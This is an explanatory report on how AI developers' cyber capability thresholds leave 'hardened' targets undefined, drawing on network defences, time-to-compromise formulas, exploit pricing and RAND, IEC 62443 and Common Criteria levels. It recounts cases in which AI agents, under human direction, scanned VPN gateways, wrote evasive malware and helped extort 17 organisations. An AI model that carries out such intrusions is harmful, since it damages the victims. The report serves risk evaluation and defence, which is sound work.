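# Target hardness in AI cyber capability thresholds

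## What cyber thresholds say about the target

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier AI frameworks, which are rules for how they will handle dangerous abilities in those models. Most of these frameworks have a passage on computer attacks, and several of the passages depend on the kind of target a model could help someone break into, such as a "hardened", "patched" or "critical" system. Hardly any of them state how well defended such a target is. The omission matters because the same model can succeed against a small firm's neglected server and fail against a bank whose security staff watch the network all day. Target hardness measures that difference by how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to have a stated chance of reaching a stated goal against a target.

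### Thresholds and what they trigger

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer or regulator decides in advance will require extra safeguards. Developers test new models to see whether they reach it. This is the most common kind of threshold for cyber risk, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Thresholds can also be based on training compute, estimated risk, or descriptions of a harmful outcome that a model might help bring about. Training compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Risk estimates are closer to what people want to know, but nobody can yet make them reliably, so capability thresholds have become the usual compromise.

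OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. Both are meant to guard against "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it, and suitable security controls while developing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards against severe harm during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified what protections would suffice.

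In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, it could not rule out the higher level, Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating in September.

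Almost all cyber thresholds rest on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with an AI model than without it. Nearly every developer also treats the discovery of zero-days as a warning sign. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so even a diligent defender has no patch to install. Developers also worry about models that could automate an end-to-end attack, from finding a way in, through moving across the network and gaining higher privileges, to stealing data or doing damage. Their concern is that such a model could work on many victims at once without waiting for a skilled operator.

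*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a spying campaign that Anthropic investigated in 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work against targets that included government agencies and technology companies.

### Attacker, action and target

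A cyber threshold can specify who is attacking, what the model does for the attacker, and what target the attacker faces. The table splits the published wordings into these three parts. OpenAI's text is from April 2025, and the company restated the Critical level in the same terms in September 2026. Meta's text comes from its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The Frontier Model Forum collected the Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind wordings in January 2026. Jackson and colleagues quote the wordings from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models. The Anthropic row gives older wording that no longer appears in the company's table of thresholds.

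| Threshold | Attacker | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Automates end-to-end operations, or automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws | "Reasonably hardened targets" for the first; not stated for the second |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model alone, or the model with only a high-level goal from a person | Develops working zero-day exploits, or devises and carries out novel attacks | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" for the first; "hardened targets" for the second |
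| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not stated | Substantially helps a damaging break-in, at much lower cost or in much less time | An environment with security "typical for that class of environment" |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not stated | Finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days | "Current popular software" |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Gives meaningful uplift to highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure; hardness not stated |
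| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or an expert with ample resources | Helps the first exploit major flaws, or the second carry out novel strategies | Not stated for the first; "hardened targets" for the second |
| G42 | Not stated | Automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage | "Unsecured or secured targets" |
| Magic | An expert, or a talented undergraduate | Makes zero-days or attacks on infrastructure far cheaper | Critical infrastructure, government secrets; hardness not stated |
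| Amazon | Moderate skill | Helps discover high-value flaws and automates their exploitation | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add harm at severe scale | Not stated |
| Anthropic (older wording) | Not stated | Enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks | Not stated |

Three of the four routes to OpenAI's thresholds describe the target as "hardened", but the thresholds do not define the word. The fourth, automated discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws, sets no standard of defence, so a model could reach High without anyone settling what "hardened" means. The step from High to Critical drops "reasonably" and adds "critical", but adding "critical" does not imply a harder target. How critical a system is depends on how much harm follows if it fails, whatever its defences, so a hospital can be critical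 and easy to break into.

OpenAI's own paraphrases further blur the difference in target hardness between High and Critical. In December 2025, it described High as the ability to develop zero-day attacks that work remotely against "well-defended systems", or to give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. In September 2026, it described Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems". The targets in these descriptions are hard to tell apart. On this reading, the levels differ in how many systems the model can break and how little human guidance it needs.

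Meta's earlier framework, the one in the Forum's table, arguably had the most concrete target of any developer's. It set a threshold at the automated compromise of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", and its examples of best practice were full patching and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. A tester could build a network to that description. It would be at least a baseline-protected target, meaning one that is patched, sensibly configured and protected by a second login factor, but has little monitoring. An actively defended target is harder because it also has internal barriers between its parts and people or tools able to detect and expel an intruder. Meta's accompanying scenario referred to "state of the art" practice, which could have meant either kind of target.

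The 2026 text drops the phrase. The environment now need only have security that is typical for its class, so a model that breaks into a hospital no better defended than other hospitals can count. Meta keeps "hardened enterprise scale environments" only in an example of an ability that might enable the attack, where the intruder must also set off no alarms. For zero-days, Meta likewise removed the requirement that the software follow best security practice, but it kept the requirement that the flaws would take expert teams a month or more to find. The new wording covers more cases, because a model no longer has to beat good defences if the damage is large enough, but testers have less guidance on what test environment to build.

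Microsoft is the only developer in the table to pair a specific type of attacker with a level of target hardness. Its Critical level covers two separate cases, a low-skilled attacker who gains the ability to exploit major flaws and an expert, well-resourced attacker who can beat hardened targets with novel strategies. Pairing experts with hardened targets makes sense because experts can already break into easy targets, so help with those would change little.

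G42's phrase covers every possible target, so the threshold depends on whether the damage would be critical. Magic instead quantifies the attacker's effort. One of its conditions is that a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This specifies skill, time, money and a goal, which are most of what a hardness measure needs. But "substantial" doesn't give a probability of success, and the figures describe how hard the target is once the attacker has the model. Magic gives no matching figures for the same student without it.

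Amazon, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not specify how hard the target is. Amazon describes its attacker in detail, including an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, but not the systems that contain the high-value flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns additional expected harm, and estimating that harm requires an assumption about how well the victims defend themselves, which the threshold leaves unstated. Anthropic's older text mentioned "hard-to-detect network intrusions", which suggests a victim with some means of detection. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyber attack. However, Jackson and colleagues point to a separate Anthropic compliance document that sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into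 tiers of risk.

### Criticism of the wording

The Frontier Model Forum found "limited consensus" on what counts as best practice in security, and suggested that the industry may need to agree on what "state of the art" means. The finding carries some weight because the Forum based its report on discussions among the firms that wrote the thresholds. The Forum also lists an autonomous attack on a hardened target among the strong indicators that a model has reached a threshold, but evaluators have no agreed specification for such a target. Two developers could run honest tests on very different networks and both report a result against a "hardened" target.

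Jackson and colleagues go further and object to undefined qualifiers, including "reasonably", which OpenAI's definition of its High level depends on. They argue that such words let each reader supply a meaning, and that the meaning can become more demanding as models improve, so that the threshold is never reached. AI Lab Watch, a project that follows developers' safety practices, also called the High cyber level "pretty vague" in its 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It added that models might give human attackers an enormous boost well before they automate anything, which a threshold about automation would miss.

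Revisions have not fixed the problem so far. In an early framework from 2023, OpenAI proposed to treat a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, for reasons that Jackson and colleagues could not establish. Meta has also removed its reference to a fully patched corporate network.

The Berkeley paper's other criticism is that when a developer reports that a model can automate attacks on hardened targets, it is unclear whether the attacker using it is a novice or an expert. An expert can correct the model's mistakes, choose better tools and take over where it gets stuck, so the same model may fail against a given network for a novice and succeed for an expert. Developers who test without expert attackers may therefore underestimate the risk. OpenAI tries to guard against this by designing its tests to approximate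 everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the system. That helps only if somebody has decided who the adversary is, and the cyber thresholds don't specify this. The Forum also observes that the frameworks generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups, though these may be able to do the greatest harm.

Jackson and colleagues want developers to replace yes-or-no cut-offs with probabilities calculated using Bayesian networks. Their paper lists the elements that recur across the industry's thresholds: the attacker's skill, novel strategies, zero-days, infrastructure as a target, multi-stage operations and full automation. Only infrastructure describes the target, and it refers to the target's importance. The list has no element for the strength of the target's defences, even though critics of the thresholds drew it up.

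### The case for leaving room

Developers have reasons for not defining the terms precisely. Anthropic holds that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety in each case, but concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

OpenAI's reason has more to do with evidence. Its automated tests measure an ability only indirectly, and better tools or techniques can later get more out of a model than the tests did. Its internal Safety Advisory Group therefore weighs the scores alongside other evidence, including how sound the tests were. A point in favour of this arrangement is that OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 when it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof.

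Meta likewise keeps no fixed set of evaluations, and it withholds the detailed steps of its attack scenarios while it works out how to balance openness against security. Any threshold that listed particular patches would also soon be out of date because, as the Forum notes, researchers find new flaws and vendors fix old ones all the time.

These are good reasons to let people weigh the evidence, but weaker reasons to leave the target undescribed. A developer can reserve judgement on whether a test result is convincing and still state whether the test network had a second login factor and someone watching the logs. OpenAI has an opportunity to do this as it revises its framework. It committed to the revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had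 begun.

### An attack on 17 organisations

Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 that shows how much can depend on how "reasonably hardened" is read. A criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to connect to a company's network from outside. It got into corporate networks, collected passwords, wrote malware that could evade detection, took sensitive data and composed ransom notes demanding up to $500,000.

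Whether this agent would have met OpenAI's High threshold through the route about end-to-end operations depends on its victims, assuming that the campaign counts as automated. That assumption is disputable, since humans still directed much of the campaign. If "reasonably hardened" means the ordinary defences of a working organisation, the model crossed the threshold 17 times, and the evasive malware suggests that it was built to get past at least some protection. If the phrase means a fully patched network with a second login factor, the campaign proves much less, because an attacker who can scan thousands of gateways can skip the good ones until a neglected one turns up. If it means "well-defended", as in OpenAI's explanation of December 2025, the campaign is even further from showing that the model crossed the threshold.

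Choosing between these readings would require a record of what each organisation had patched, how its staff logged in and whether anyone was monitoring its systems. The number of victims and the size of the ransom don't provide that information. On the first reading, OpenAI would have to put its High-level safeguards against misuse in place before releasing such a model. On the other two, this route to the threshold would not require OpenAI to do anything.

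## What makes a target hard to attack

An estimate of how hard a target is to attack has to specify the attacker's resources, the goal and the chance of success, as well as the target's defences. Even a full record of the 17 extorted organisations' defences would therefore not show how hard they were to attack. To take an invented example, an estimate might say that a competent criminal with $20,000 has an even chance of copying a company's customer database within a month. Without the chance of success, the estimate would mean little, because a weak attacker can get lucky and a patient one will eventually get into almost any target.

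How hard a target is to attack depends on the attacker's goal. At a manufacturer with 500 staff, an attacker who wants to steal one file needs a single account that can open it, and may finish before anyone notices. Encrypting the whole company for ransom takes administrator rights over most of its computers, and usually access to the backups too, since otherwise the company can restore its data and refuse to pay. To damage a machine on the factory floor, the attacker must get from the office network to the one that controls the machines, learn enough about the process to push it past its limits, and overcome any safety system that would stop it. The same company can be easy to steal from and nearly impossible to damage physically, so its hardness can only be rated for a particular goal. The extortionist needed only data worth a ransom, so that case is little evidence of how hard it would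 have been to shut the 17 organisations down.

### The defences an intruder meets

An intruder first meets whatever the target exposes to the internet, such as web servers, login pages and remote-access gateways. Making these unreachable from the internet pushes the attacker towards slower methods, such as deceiving an employee. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of which security measures work and found that managing this exposure was consistently the most effective, followed by the pace of patching. Organisations often fail to manage their exposure because they lose track of what they have connected. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*, a voluntary baseline from the US government's cybersecurity agency, therefore include a list of every networked device, updated at least monthly. Such a list does not cover the exposure that suppliers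 create. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 breaches, found that 48% involved a third party.

Patching removes the flaws that attackers already know how to use. Against a fully patched system they need a zero-day or a different way in, such as a stolen password. Most organisations patch too slowly to get the full benefit. According to the security firm Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Yet in Verizon's data on flaws that CISA lists as already under attack, the median time to fix a flaw completely was 43 days, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch exploited flaws (Poireault, 2026). Both medians are far longer than a week, though they come from different data and may not measure quite the same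 thing.

Even instant patching would leave targets exposed for a time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes a year of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, found that exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch was released. That average must include many zero-days, which are vulnerabilities exploited before a patch exists.

A second login factor makes a stolen or guessed password much less useful. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimates, from five months of data on Microsoft's business accounts in 2022, that attackers took over about 1% of accounts without a second factor and 0.008% of accounts with one, a reduction of 99.2%. When attackers tried to use an account's leaked password, the second factor stopped 98.6% of attacks. Codes sent by text message failed more often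 (1.66%) than an authenticator app (about 1%).

These averages probably reflect mass attacks more than determined ones. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier Google research on consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. Determined attackers often bypass the second factor. Kutscher describes groups that do this by phoning a help desk or stealing the tokens and cookies that keep a user logged in. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) tested account recovery on 71 websites and found that many let anyone who controlled the user's email turn off the second factor. Some accounts also lack a second factor, particularly those that software uses to log in to other software, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*.

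Segmentation divides a network so that breaking into one part does not open the rest. The attacker has to find another way through at each boundary, which takes time and creates more chances of discovery. CISA recommends blocking all connections between office computers and operational technology (OT) by default, and sending the necessary ones through a closely monitored checkpoint. OT is the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Segmentation fails when an attacker can bypass the boundaries, for example with a password that works on both sides or through a management system. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups attack the software that runs an organisation's virtual machines, which lets them disable all of those machines at once, however well each one is protected.

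The intruder also has to stay unnoticed for as long as the job takes. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the American defence research organisation CNA, modelled contests between intruders and defenders and compared the results with real data. It concluded that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defender is at detecting. If that is right, good monitoring makes a target much harder to attack, but many victims don't have it. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, Kutscher reports, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases, and only 52% of victims found the first evidence themselves. Gateways and routers often can't run detection software at all. One backdoor on such devices stayed for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days for which many organisations keep their logs.

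Detection helps only if someone responds in time. Many criminals who break into networks pass their access to another group, which steals the data or encrypts the machines. The median delay before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. A security team that leaves a minor alert until the afternoon may find the second group already at work.

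The ability to recover makes lasting disruption harder to achieve, though it doesn't keep intruders out or prevent theft. A company that can rebuild its systems from backups has less reason to pay a ransom, which may partly explain why 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data didn't pay. CISA advises storing backups separately and testing them at least once a year. Attackers have adapted by targeting backups first. Kutscher describes groups deleting them from cloud storage before demanding payment.

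A network with many defences can still have an easy route through them. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report on the company's own security programme, observes that the worst failures usually come from several gaps that an attacker can link together, such as a neglected machine and an account with too many rights, rather than from one missing control. A network's hardness is therefore closer to the difficulty of the easiest route to the attacker's goal than to the combined strength of its defences.

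### Products, networks and physical processes

People use "hardened" for at least three kinds of target. A software product is hardened if its flaws are difficult to find and exploit. A modern browser, for example, runs code from web pages in a sandbox with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the browser will often need a second one to escape. An organisation's network is hardened if it has the defences described above and staff who maintain them. A physical process, such as a chemical reaction or a spinning turbine, may be hardened by its own safety systems, which shut it down even after an attacker controls the computers.

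AI developers' thresholds mix the first two meanings. Meta, for example, has one threshold for breaking into networks and another for flaws in popular software. A test against software provides little evidence about a network. If a company keeps every browser fully patched but lets staff reach its network from home with only a password, an attacker can guess a password without touching the browser. The browser may be very expensive to break, but it adds almost nothing to the company's hardness.

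An organization can be hard to attack even when one of the products it uses is easy to break. A well-run bank may have one old laptop with an out-of-date browser, which an attacker can take over using a published exploit. Reaching the customer records may still be very hard, because the attacker has to get past the bank's internal barriers before the security team notices and disconnects the laptop.

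### Mean time to compromise

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wanted to measure how much a set of security improvements had helped a small industrial control system. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), they estimated how many days an attacker would need to gain a given level of control over one component. In their model, an attacker can take three routes.

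1. The attacker already has an exploit for one of the component's known flaws. This route takes one working day on average (t₁ = 1). Its probability is P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k), where v is the number of known flaws on the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k is the number of known flaws in a public database, then 9,447. The paper sets m at 50 for a novice and 450 for an expert.

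2. The component has known flaws, but the attacker has no exploit ready. The attacker picks one flaw after another and tries to find or write an exploit, at 5.8 days per attempt. The average time, t₂, is 5.8 days multiplied by the expected number of attempts.

3. Neither of these works, so the attacker waits for a new flaw or discovers one. This takes t₃ = (1/f − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days, where f is the share of flaws that the attacker has the skill to exploit and 30.42 is the average number of days between new flaws. The paper sets f at 0.15 for a novice and 1 for an expert.

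The expected time to compromise is the average of the three, weighted by how likely each one is:

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

Here u = (1 − f)^v is the chance that the attacker can't exploit any of the known flaws. For an expert facing 19 known flaws, P₁ is about 0.6 and u is zero, so T is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days. The table gives the paper's results, in days, for the most vulnerable component.

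| Component | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before improvements (19 known flaws) | 55.5 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| After improvements (11 known flaws) | 79.1 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Hypothetical, no known flaws | 193.4 | 92.0 | 45.9 | 21.0 |

The improvements removed 86% of the serious flaws that a scanner found across the whole system, but they added less than a day to the expert's time on this component. The novice's time rose by about 42%, although the paper's text gives a range of 13% to 30% for all skill levels. Removing the last 11 flaws would have helped far more, because the attacker would then have had to wait for a new flaw.

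The model treats the attacker's skill and the target's condition as separate inputs, as a threshold would need to. If an AI model gave a novice all the abilities of an expert, the AI model's uplift would be the difference between the first and last columns. The numbers deserve little trust. McQueen and colleagues say that they chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily", that they did not validate their estimates, and that the formula for P₁ wrongly assumes exploits are spread evenly across flaws. They based the values of f on one expert's assessment of 20 flaws. The 5.8 days came from a 2004 report on how long exploit code took to appear after a flaw became public, and looks very long compared with Mandiant's recent figures.

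The formula also leaves out the defender, so a component gets the same score whether or not anyone is monitoring it during the novice's 79 days. And it gives an average time, but the definition of hardness requires a probability of success by a deadline.

Later work addressed some of the other problems. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System*, linked the stages of an attack into a graph, so the estimate could cover a route through several components. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* divided a network into zones and used models of predator behaviour from biology to predict the attacker's path. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* corrected mathematical and methodological faults in the original metric.

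### The price of a working exploit

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring security in money. A product's "cost to break" (CTB) is the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it: CTB = min E(Cᵢ), where Cᵢ is the cost to person i and the minimum is taken over everyone who might try.

Nobody can observe the cost to break a product directly, but rewards can put limits on it. If a company offers $50,000 for a working exploit against a rival's product and somebody sells it one, a criminal could have bought the same exploit for that price, so the cost to break is at most $50,000. The company can also offer a reward for every new flaw in its own product and fix each one that people report. Schechter argues that when the reports stop, the cost to break is at least the size of the reward. Raising the reward gradually would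 let the company find the right level without overpaying.

The lower limit is the weaker of the two, because it assumes that anyone able to break the product would claim the reward. A spy agency that has found a flaw may keep it secret and use it. The measure also reflects the most capable person in the market, so it doesn't show how hard the product would be for a novice to break, with or without an AI model.

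Reusable attacks further complicate measuring hardness by cost. Schechter suggests that a system costing at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but adds in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An exploit for popular software may work on thousands of victims, so the first break-in could cost a great deal and the next almost nothing, until the victims install a patch.

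Exploit prices are most useful for judging hardened products. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an online analysis of the exploit market, notes that buyers rarely pay for a single flaw. Many want a chain of exploits that works from start to finish, and in 2025 Apple raised its top reward for a full chain to $2 million. That reward gives a rough idea of how hard Apple's products are to break, but it doesn't measure the security of a company that issues iPhones to all its staff and whose help desk will reset a password for any convincing caller.

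### Four kinds of target

Neither measure can yet give a dependable number for a whole organisation, so broad descriptions are more practical. Four labels cover most of the cases that matter for AI thresholds:

- A weakly defended target has unpatched known flaws, exposed services or weak logins, and nobody watching.
- A baseline-protected target has patches and a second login factor, but little monitoring.
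- An actively defended target adds segmentation and a working watch for intruders.
- An isolated target has no connection to outside networks, or almost none. Some industrial controllers are like this.

The first three run from easier to harder for most goals, but the fourth, isolation, shouldn't be ranked above them on the same scale. Isolation makes a system hard to reach but doesn't strengthen its other defences. An isolated controller may run old software that its owner can't safely patch, with a default password and no logs. A criminal on another continent may be unable to reach that controller but find a closely watched bank only difficult to attack. A contractor who can plug a laptop into the controller may find the bank much harder.

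One company can contain all four kinds of target: for example, a forgotten test server, ordinary office laptops, a closely watched data centre and a disconnected machine in the workshop. The relevant label is that of the systems on the attacker's route to the goal. Some systems fit no label well, such as a network with excellent monitoring but slow patching.

A target's label can also change quickly. When someone discloses a serious flaw in a remote-access gateway, a baseline-protected company that uses it becomes easier to attack that day, even though the company has changed nothing. It stays easier to attack until it installs the patch, which would take about six weeks at the median pace Verizon reports.

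## Scales that pair attacker levels with security levels

The four labels sort targets by their defences, but an evaluator also needs to know which attackers those defences would stop. Several existing schemes rank attackers by skill and resources, and rank systems by the strongest attacker each should withstand. These schemes were designed to help defenders decide how much protection to buy, but an evaluator can use the same pairs of levels to describe how much an AI model adds to an attacker's capability.

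### RAND's attacker and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), covers the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its abilities. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should usually stop an OC3 attack. The categories rate the operation rather than the group behind it, so a low-effort attack by a capable gang counts as OC2.

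The attacker definitions below follow *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that reprints them. Each security level also includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Pair | Attacking operation | Typical attackers | Some controls at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | Second login factor, fairly frequent updates, backups, basic incident response |
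| OC2, SL2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | Hardware login keys for sensitive access, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software interface to the weights, automated anomaly detection, two independent layers of security |
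| OC4, SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Many intelligence agencies | Isolated storage for the weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Completely isolated network for the weights, strict limits on suppliers, eight layers |

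RAND's higher security levels give less assurance that a system will stop the attackers they are paired with. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, but for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most top-priority operations.

RAND based the pairs on interviews with 32 experts in security and AI. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and the experts rated how feasible each would be for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If a method scored above 1 for a category, RAND generally put the controls against it in the matching security level or a lower one. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company concerned only about criminals can leave out defences against them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, so some scores may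 reflect few opinions.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3's controls would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels of the scale are therefore much less certain than the lower ones.

RAND also concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 in 2024. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, are developing a roadmap and a standard for it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which contains 43 controls and aims for protection at this level by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan.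 SL5 is still being planned, so nobody can yet test a model on a target at that level.

### Levels for industrial plants and organisations

Industrial engineers had a similar scale long before RAND. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, has four security levels. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from an industry alliance that promotes the standards, lists the attacker that each level should resist:

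- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation.
- Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, moderate motivation and skills specific to industrial systems.
- Level 4 protects against attackers with the same means and skills as at level 3, but more resources and high motivation.

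These definitions contain no budgets, team sizes or deadlines, so two assessors could easily disagree about what "moderate resources" are. Motivation is also an awkward addition, because it affects whether somebody attacks and how long they persist, but a highly motivated attacker with no skill is still unlikely to succeed. RAND's figures are rough, but an evaluator can apply them by giving a test team several weeks and $10,000.

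The IEC 62443 standards define more precisely than RAND what a level applies to. The owner of a plant divides it into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and each zone gets its own rating. According to IEC, which publishes the standards jointly with the International Society of Automation, that rating is strictly a list of seven numbers, such as (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). They cover login controls, limits on what users may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events and availability. Here the first number is 3 and the sixth is 1, so the zone has strong login controls but little ability to respond to an intruder who gets past them. Calling the zone "level 3" would hide this weakness. "SL3" is also ambiguous, because RAND and IEC 62443 use it for different things.

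Cyber Prep, from the American non-profit MITRE, applies to whole organisations. *Improving Cyber Security and Mission Assurance via Cyber Preparedness (Cyber Prep) Levels* (Bodeau, Graubart and Greene, 2009) matches five levels of threat, from vandalism to warfare, with five levels of preparedness. What counts as a successful defence changes with the level. At level 1, the organisation tries to keep attackers outside its perimeter. At level 3, it expects some to get in and tries to detect them before they establish a foothold. At levels 4 and 5, it assumes that they have a lasting foothold and tries to limit the theft and keep working. A level 4 organisation can suffer a break-in and still have defended itself as it intended, which is another reason to state the attacker's goal before estimating the chance of success.

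MITRE later moved away from a single level. *Cyber Prep 2.0* (Bodeau and Graubart, 2017) describes attackers by their intent, scope, timeframe and capabilities, and defenders by their governance, operations and engineering. It can therefore describe an organisation that is strong in one respect and weak in another, as real ones often are. The drawback for AI evaluation is the number of combinations. Five grades for each of the three aspects of defence would make 125 kinds of target, too many to build and test.

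### Points for attacks on products

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, uses points instead of descriptions. Under its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), an evaluator scores a successful attack on five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and exploit it | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
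| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

An attack that scores 0–9 requires Basic attack potential. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A product's resistance depends on the lowest-scoring attack that works against it.

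The methodology gives the example of a terminal that people unlock with a number of four to six digits. The system forbids repeated digits and simple runs such as 3456. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, less 14 runs, which leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average, the attacker needs 2,513 guesses to find the right number, which takes about 42 hours. A time between a day and a week scores 1 point. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminals, so the total stays at 1. The product therefore fails at every level of resistance, and an AI model could hardly make the attack easier.

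An invented attack on a better product takes an expert (6) six weeks (7) and requires restricted design information (3), brief access to the product (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 21, which is High. If an AI model lets a proficient attacker do the same work in two weeks, expertise falls to 3 points and time to 2, so the total is 13, or Enhanced-Basic. The product formerly resisted attackers of Moderate potential and now resists only those of Basic potential, although nobody has changed it. The calculation also shows that the model reduced the skill and time needed, while the attacker still had to obtain the design information, the access and the equipment.

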